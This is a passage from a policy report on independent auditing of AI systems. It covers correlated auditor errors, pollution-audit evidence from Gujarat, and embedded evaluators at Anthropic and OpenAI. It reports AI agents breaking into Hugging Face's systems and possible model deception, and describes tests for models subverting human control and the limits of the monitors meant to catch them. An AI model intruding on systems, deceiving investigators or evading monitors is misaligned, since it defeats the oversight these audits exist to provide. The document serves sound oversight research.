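The second axis matters because two AI systems built from the same parts tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose the assistant checks each dose before it replies and misses 10% of the wrong ones. An AI auditor then reads the conversations and also misses 10%. Write p_A and p_B for the two miss rates and ρ for the correlation between the misses, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide:

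```
chance both miss = p_A × p_B + ρ × √(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B))

ρ = 0:     0.1 × 0.1         = 1%
ρ = 0.5:   0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%
ρ = 1:     0.01 + 1 × 0.09   = 10%
```

The assistant's own check misses 100 of 1,000 wrong doses. An auditor whose errors are uncorrelated with the check's errors catches 90 of those 100. If the correlation is 0.5, the auditor catches only 45. If it is 1, the auditor catches none, even though it still catches 90% of all wrong doses when tested alone.

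Two versions of a model can make the same error because both learned the same wrong dose from the same web page. A hidden instruction in a document that misleads one model will often mislead a closely related model too.

Adding AI auditors of the same kind helps less than it seems to. The correction for several conversations from one user applies to auditors too, so n auditors whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of auditors is equivalent to no more than two independent ones. Models from different companies can have this problem too. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that was equivalent to about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges scored generated text, so the figure may differ for audits.

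The correlation between pairs of judges also doesn't determine how many faults a large panel would miss. Nine judges with these figures would all miss about 4.6% of faults if the shared errors come from faults that no judge can detect, but only about 0.9% if some faults are merely harder to detect than others. An auditor would need to test at least three judges together to tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

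A pharmacist shares no software with the assistant, and a simple program that compares each dose with a published table shares very little. Both can still make some of the same mistakes as the assistant. Knight and Leveson found in an experiment that 27 programs written separately to one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. The dose-checking program would also miss any danger it was not written to check for, such as an allergy.

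Ghanem and Al-Bander used this model to compare ways of spending an audit budget. They calculated how likely each audit was to find and report a fault that the audited system had missed, based on the type of fault that the audit handled worst. An outside firm using the same model family as the audited system scored 8.9%, even with tamper-evident records. An internal team with different technology and the strongest kind of records scored 51.6%.

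On these figures, changing the auditor's technology matters more than hiring an outsider. But the figures rest on assumptions, including that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds and a hired outside firm reports 90%. Evidence from pollution audits suggests that 90% can be much too high.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the state's pollution board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But most of these factories chose and paid their own auditors, and the fee for an audit was often less than the cost of the measurements it required.

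Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system for two years. The sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw placed 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
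2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeats.

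The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants audited under the old rules, to check how honestly those auditors reported. The auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

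The new rules cut such false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them under the new rules. The improvement therefore came largely from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% fall. The effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

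The share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. These plants were the most likely to be penalized after an honest report, since the board responded to readings over ten times the limit with closure warnings or power cuts more than 70% of the time, but rarely did so for small breaches.

Gujarat adopted much of the system across the state in 2015. 3ie (2019) lists the changes as random assignment, a predetermined fee and repeat checks by academic auditors. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator's staff can choose who audits a plant.

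The experiment also gives a rough estimate of how often hired auditors report violations. Under the old rules, 44% of the repeat readings were over the limit, but only about 16% of the auditors' readings were, so the auditors reported roughly 35% of the violations. Under the new rules, they reported about 86%. If AI auditors behaved like those under the old rules, the outside firm in Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculation would score about 3.5% instead of 8.9%.

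### Which parts carry over to AI

Random assignment and central payment could work in much the same way for AI audits. A regulator could charge developers a levy, keep a list of qualified auditors and draw one at random for each audit. The system would need enough competent firms to draw from. In the first year of the experiment, 42 firms were auditing plants. If only three firms could audit a large language model and two had worked for its developer, only one would be eligible.

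AI audits are in one way easier to recheck than factory inspections. A factory's pollution may change between two visits, but a stored conversation stays the same, so a second reviewer can judge exactly what the first one read. If an auditor deliberately passes ten failures and a second reviewer rereads a random 20% of the cases, there is an 89% chance that the second reviewer will see at least one of the ten.

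New test questions are harder to repeat, because the developer may have updated the model since the audit.

A larger difference is that pollution can be measured in standard units. Honest chemists testing the same pipe should get similar readings, but two doctors may honestly disagree about whether an AI's answer needed a warning. A bonus for agreeing with the second reviewer could then reward auditors for guessing that reviewer's opinion. If the auditor and the reviewer used the same AI judge, they could make the same mistakes and both look accurate.

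The experiment also tested the reforms together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still get work despite the repeat checks. If the fee were too low, even a randomly assigned auditor would have reason to skip measurements.

Some separate evidence suggests that the bonus itself had an effect. When the bonus began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But every auditor under the new rules became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused part of the increase.

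An AI law that copied only the central fund might not reduce false reports by 80%. It would also need penalties, since the plants' regulator could cut off their electricity. A developer that faces no consequences for a bad report has less reason to fix the problem.

### Credit ratings and other audit markets

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because many earn their fees from the companies whose debt they rate. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one that charged the companies and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

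Another study they cite, by Griffin and Tang, compared how two teams at a single rating agency assessed collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of loans. The surveillance team's assessments were more accurate than those of the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Neither study assigned payment at random, so their evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, but both results are what one would expect if fees influence judgement.

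*Outsider Oversight* reviews similar evidence from other industries. Drivers who can choose where to have their cars inspected favour lenient stations. In almost 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were more lenient towards companies they had inspected before. Financial auditors did worse work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services from them later.

Selling other services does not always distort an audit. One study of expert reports for companies facing a takeover found that the prospect of selling more services did not lower the reports' quality, although it may have lowered the fees.

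### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first place to require independent audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) explains that, to be independent under the law, an auditor must not have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, or have a financial interest in the organisations that did. But the employer still hires the auditor, and Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the law's definition covers only the first of their three axes.

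The employer also strongly influences the evidence. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, auditors must normally use historical data from the employer or from other users of the tool. If an employer never recorded applicants' race or sex, the auditor may have to construct test data, and the results can vary greatly depending on how the auditor does so.

Most employers lease these tools from other companies, and the law places no obligations on those companies. *Null Compliance* (2024) notes that the employer and its auditor typically have no direct access to the tool's training data or inner workings.

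For that study, 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. This does not show that the other employers broke the law, since some may not have used such tools. Employers also have wide discretion over whether a tool is covered. If an employer says that its managers give more weight to interviews than to the software's score, the tool may fall outside the law. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether one was required, which is the situation the study's title refers to.

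Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the threshold in a rule of thumb from US discrimination law. The ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 42% of women, the ratio is 0.84. The tools may have been that even-handed. Employers with worse results may also have kept them private, since publishing could invite a discrimination case that costs more than the city's fines, which are at most $547,500 a year according to the study. Readers could see only the audits that employers chose to publish, however honest the auditors were.

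The city's supervision was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". According to a press release reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

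*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the department checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, and only 3 of the 12 test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's complaint line reached the right place. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, which include more proactive reviews.

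### The EU's conditions for platform auditors

The EU's rules for auditing large platforms are more detailed. Article 37(3) of the Digital Services Act requires the auditing organisation to be independent of the platform and free of conflicts of interest. It sets three specific conditions:

- Other services: the auditor must not have sold the platform non-audit services related to the matters audited in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
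- Length of engagement: the auditor must not have carried out these audits for the same platform for more than 10 consecutive years.
- Fees: the fee must not depend on the result.

The first two conditions also cover companies connected to the platform. Audits happen at least once a year, so a firm that keeps the job can almost never sell related advice to the platform. It can still sell unrelated services, such as tax advice, and these may be worth more than the audit.

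The ten-year limit is long compared with Gujarat's three-year limit, which did not prevent widespread false reporting. The ban on result-based fees stops a platform from paying more for a favorable report, but the platform still selects and pays the auditor. Article 37(3) does not stop it from hiring a different firm after an unfavorable report, so an auditor who hopes to keep the client still has a reason to be lenient. The three conditions also do not address whether the auditor's AI tools use the same model as the platform's.

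Article 37(3) also requires auditors to have proven expertise in risk management, as well as technical competence, objectivity and professional ethics. They therefore need to know the subject well while staying commercially separate from the platform, and there may be few organisations that can do both.

### Proposals for frontier AI companies

Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards for auditing frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. These safeguards go beyond the EU's conditions in several respects.

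One proposal would require disclosure of financial relationships between auditors and developers. Readers could then see, for example, that a developer supplied half of its auditor's income, but disclosure alone would not make the auditor less dependent on that income.

Cooling-off periods would apply to people who move between auditors and AI companies. Without them, an auditor might go easy on a company that could soon offer them a job, and a former company employee might audit their own work.

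One proposal to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor is to standardise the terms of engagement. If every contract gave the auditor the same access, for instance, a developer could not choose the firm that asked to see the least. A developer could still choose the firm with the most forgiving staff, however, unless auditors were assigned at random.

The report also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. *Outsider Oversight* recommends considering a central fund, along with having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention insurers as another possible third party. An insurer that pays for harm has a reason to want accurate reports, but perhaps only about harms its policy covers.

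Brundage and colleagues also want outsiders to check the auditors. They propose published assessments of audit quality, funded by AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers, and a nonprofit supervisor modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The United States created that board in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had also paid its auditor large consulting fees. Some evidence suggests that supervision helps. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study which found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not.

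Brundage and colleagues propose giving each audit one of four assurance levels to show how far the auditor had to trust the company. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. The second requires more non-public information and a look at the company as a whole. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the top two infeasible for now.

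Several of the report's authors work for organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies. They know the practical obstacles well, but their employers could gain from greater demand for audits.

### What distance costs

The main objection to strict independence is that auditors learn by working closely with a company. The August 2025 faults at Anthropic, for example, affected only some servers and barely changed the overall average. An auditor who knew how the company routed requests would have thought to compare the servers, but a newcomer might not have. *Outsider Oversight* describes a similar trade-off in food safety, where frequent contact can make inspectors more expert but also expose them to pressure and bribery.

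Unless the law forces the developer to cooperate, a more independent auditor may also get less access. A developer might show its model's weights to a firm it has worked with for years but refuse an unfamiliar one that a regulator picked at random.

One reply is that choosing an auditor and deciding how long it stays are separate matters. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assign an auditor for longer than a year if the auditor needs time to learn a client's business. An auditor with a fixed five-year term could learn how the developer's systems work without having to please the developer to keep the job.

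The evidence on forced rotation is mixed. One study of financial audits found few benefits from replacing the partner in charge, but it also found that companies corrected their past accounts more often in the first two years after a change. This suggests that a newcomer sometimes notices what a predecessor missed.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit organisation that lacks some of the skills it needs could hire subcontractors or join a consortium. To audit the assistant, a firm that understands language models could work with a hospital's pharmacists. But each subcontractor has its own financial ties, which the audit firm would also have to check and disclose.

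A good relationship with a company does not guarantee an auditor access. HireVue chose its own auditor and still showed it very little. *Outsider Oversight* also cites a study of the accounting firm PwC's factory audits, which missed major violations partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. A legal right of access would be more reliable. To protect secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest measures such as letting only part of the audit team see certain material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

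Detailed knowledge of a system and independence from its developer can come from different auditors. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges repeated readings at plants that they never audited themselves, so they did not depend on those plants for work. Similarly, a developer's regular auditor could examine the system in depth while a separate team, with no prospect of work from the developer, judged a random sample of the cases again. But the Gujarat experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the people repeating the checks might begin to collude with the auditors.

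## Outside auditors inside AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside auditors work inside the company for an extended period. These embedded auditors, whom the companies call evaluators or assessors, can learn how a developer's systems work in ways a visiting firm cannot. But they depend on the developer for data and for permission to talk to staff. Both companies had recently signed a White House accord that included independent evaluation but set no rules for it.

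### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models. The team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

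Anthropic's staff may share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the exceptions: customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. For example, METR could write that its second conclusion depends on a redacted figure and that the figure should have been left in.

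Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information, can publish without approval, and have the same right as METR to challenge redactions.

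Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Unlike those banks, Anthropic chose its own examiners.

Anthropic's agreement with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, raises more obvious questions about money. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic will fund the evaluation work directly. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code. By Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should be financially and operationally independent of the company it evaluates, and Accenture does not appear to meet that standard.

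### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will run two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.
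- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models after training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings.

Apollo has given the most detail about its terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and test four claims:

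1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert human control.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion when OpenAI's staff used them.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

These claims work much like audit criteria, because Apollo can find each one supported or unsupported. Apollo will publish two reports describing its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess.

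OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also request a delay in publication.

Under a stricter rule, Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week in September, Apollo could look for a gap in the monitor's records and report any it found. If it found no independent evidence and OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

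The table compares the terms that the companies and evaluators have announced.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who pays | METR's donors; AI companies supply free tokens | Not stated | METR's donors for METR; not stated for the other two |
| Who sets the scope | Not stated, but METR controls its methods | Apollo and OpenAI, by agreement | Each assessor and OpenAI, by agreement |
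| Can the auditor draw its own cases from logs? | Not stated; customer data excluded | Not stated | Not stated |
| Staff interviews | Staff may talk to METR as to a colleague, except on excluded subjects | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can ask for others | Approved researchers for Transluce; not stated for METR and Goodfire |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance; METR may dispute them publicly | Confidential information; Apollo may explain the effect | Confidential information |
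| Publication | No veto | Two reports; OpenAI may request delays | OpenAI may request delays |

Access to logs matters most for a post-deployment audit. Without it, an auditor with a desk, a laptop and the right to publish may still see only the cases that the developer picks.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's safety documents for a year before it began working inside the company. The first document was a report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model's own actions contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could see what the public version left out.

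Anthropic again shared an unredacted report for METR's March 2026 review, which covered sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the report generally represented its evidence clearly.

METR's May 2026 review was more critical. It examined Anthropic's argument about catastrophic risk from models that automate AI research and found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report.

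For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had a version of Anthropic's report with five passages that the company had removed from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions.

A reviewer can use this material to find a weak argument or a missing step, but false answers are much harder to detect because the company wrote both the report and the replies. If Anthropic had told METR that a monitor caught 90% of failures, METR could have asked how the company measured that, but it would have needed the underlying cases to check the figure.

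METR also tried a process that covered several companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote private reports for the companies, and the companies approved what it could disclose. METR said that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

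METR could not give readers the same assurance in November, when its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

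METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August edition and drew on a private version of it. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

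Together with the May review, this is some evidence that an auditor can criticise a company that invited it in. It is weaker evidence that an auditor would do so when the stakes are higher, because METR agreed with Anthropic in its November review that the immediate danger was low.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI's first experience with outside investigators that summer was much shorter. In July 2026, agents running on its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate.

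According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the two organisations planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

OpenAI had selected the earlier transcripts itself. Davi Ottenheimer, a security writer and critic of METR, reports in *METR DFIR Role* (2026) that for the first two visits the researchers had 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a search can be a reasonable start to an incident investigation, but it would miss an intrusion that left none of the expected signs.

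The agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI had the right to redact the report and removed non-public information from the published version. METR and Redwood edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them.

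They also admitted worrying that a difficult experience might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and said this worry influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. METR takes no money from AI companies, so a fee cannot explain this. The prospect of future access can affect an auditor's judgement much as the prospect of future fees can.

### The dispute over redaction

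Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Yet both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

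The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at another developer at the same time.

Their fear has some basis. Ottenheimer notes that METR disclosed two security failures in August. Someone had used a stolen key to spend about $600,000 of its computing credits over three weeks before anyone noticed, and a fault in a public website had exposed unpublished test data.

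Anthropic said the Reuters account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

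Cases are hardest when the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. METR's November assessment of Anthropic is an example, because explaining why research has sped up could help a competitor speed up too. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes would give others a roadmap and so increase the risks that worried METR.

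This argument is serious and would apply even if Anthropic had no commercial interest in secrecy. But readers cannot tell which redactions protect the public and which protect the company. METR's right to describe the redactions at least lets readers learn which conclusions they have to take on trust. A second outside auditor with access to the full text could reduce how much they have to take on trust, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated other auditors' readings.

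McCandlish also said that the assessment began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment. The October terms limit redactions to certain categories, but whether they would have left more evidence in the report depends on how Anthropic defines those categories. Its announcement lists information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material.

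### Which staff an auditor may talk to

Employees often know about undocumented problems and can tell an auditor which logs to request. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who wanted to report a problem without the company's knowledge could not safely go to Apollo.

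Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the station that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He still welcomed the programme and considered the four organisations good choices.

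In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators employee-like access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasts that promise with the evaluators' terms. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, and Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. METR's work is also narrower in scope than it proposed in October. Mother Jones has a conflict of interest of its own, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

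OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

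These replies answer part of the objection. An assessor can probably get an interview with someone it asks for, but it first has to know that the person exists and has something to say. The request also reveals to OpenAI what the assessor is investigating, which could let the company correct a problem before the interview. Evaluators had asked for more in a public letter in September, which more than 200 researchers have signed. They wanted broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

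### Small teams and who funds them

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established practice.

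Whether six auditors are enough depends on the task. Six people working full-time for a month have about 960 hours. If they spent two minutes on each short conversation, they could read 28,800, which would give them a 94% chance of finding at least one instance of a failure that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. If they spent half an hour on each long agent run, they could read only 1,920, and even if every one were acceptable, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.16%. Either way, they would have no time left to conduct interviews or design their own tests.

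Small teams therefore rely on AI to read for them. METR and Redwood delegated much of their analysis at OpenAI to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' reports often left out key details or were wrong or overconfident.

Ottenheimer adds that the investigators used about $400,000 in credits donated by OpenAI for a model that had taken part in the incident, and that they acknowledged they could not rule out deception by that model. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, an audit that depended on such an analysis would score 0 for shared components, whoever paid for it.

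Hiring more people is expensive. METR lists 25 technical staff on its website, so a team of six would equal about a quarter of them. METR is also running two assessments at OpenAI. It recently advertised a cyberforensics job with a salary of $402,048 to $578,583. Six people at the bottom of that range would cost about $2.4 million a year in salaries. In its November 2025 progress report, METR estimated that it would need about $5 million for each main area of work in 2026.

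METR raises its money from foundations, individuals and pooled funds, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones, so it is much less dependent on the companies it examines than Faculty is. However, it uses large amounts of free tokens that the companies provide, and a company could make its work harder by withdrawing them.

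Each company still decides which evaluators to admit, so donations do not solve the problem of selection. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access, even if nobody says so. OpenAI works with four organisations, which makes it harder for one lenient assessor to determine the overall findings. But OpenAI chose all four, and because each covers a different subject, their reports will provide few direct checks on one another.

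### How little of this work covers public use

Most of this work concerns models before the public uses them. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. METR will study a training run there, Goodfire will look inside models as they train, and Transluce will examine OpenAI's own tests. Neither company's announced terms include a random sample of public conversations.

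If the assistant's developer admitted auditors on these terms, the auditors would probably never read the painkiller conversation. METR may publish about incidents at Anthropic, some of which could involve the public. But incidents are not a random sample, and the ban on customer data would make it hard to look for similar unreported cases.

Auditors have good reasons to start with a company's internal use of its models. Staff can use new models before the public can, and the agents they run may have access to the developer's own code and computers. If a model tried to escape its developer's control, the first evidence might appear in internal logs. Starting there also protects customers who never agreed to let an auditor read their conversations.

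Apollo's third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, is the closest to what a post-deployment audit examines, because it concerns how systems behaved with real users, even if those users work for OpenAI. It is also hard to establish by sampling. If Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen agent runs out of 20 million and found no attempts, as many as 20,000 runs could still contain one.

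OpenAI's monitor would let Apollo search far more runs, and the evidence OpenAI has promised for the first stage includes its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. But to estimate how many attempts the monitor misses, Apollo would still need to draw its own cases from the runs the monitor did not flag.

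## What laws require and what has been proposed

Apollo can draw such cases only if OpenAI agrees. A law could take that choice away from the developer, and the EU and several American states have recently passed laws on how AI companies must examine their models. How much control each law leaves to the developer depends partly on who collects the data, selects the cases, appoints the auditor and sees the report.

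### In force: EU rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act has regulated general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, since August 2025. Article 55 places the strictest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. These developers must test their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

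A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

Developers that sign must have qualified outsiders of their choosing evaluate each of these models, in addition to doing their own tests. They can skip this step if the model is no riskier than a similar one already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified.

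The code also requires developers to monitor their models after release, through means such as user feedback, anonymous reports and rewards for finding faults. To support this, developers must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator could use this access to put thousands of new questions to a model, but the code does not give evaluators access to conversations with real users.

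The evaluations concentrate on large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so they would mostly not cover wrong doses of painkiller. Incident reporting is broader. If the adult dose killed the child, a developer that had signed the code would have to report the death within ten days of learning that its model was involved, but it might never learn of the conversation.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents and other information from a developer and order the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

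Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, with access through an API or to the source code. Because the developer would not appoint these experts, they would rank well above a hired firm on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. The Commission can use this power only when the developer's information is insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risks, so the process is closer to an incident investigation than to a yearly audit.

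### In force: California's SB 53

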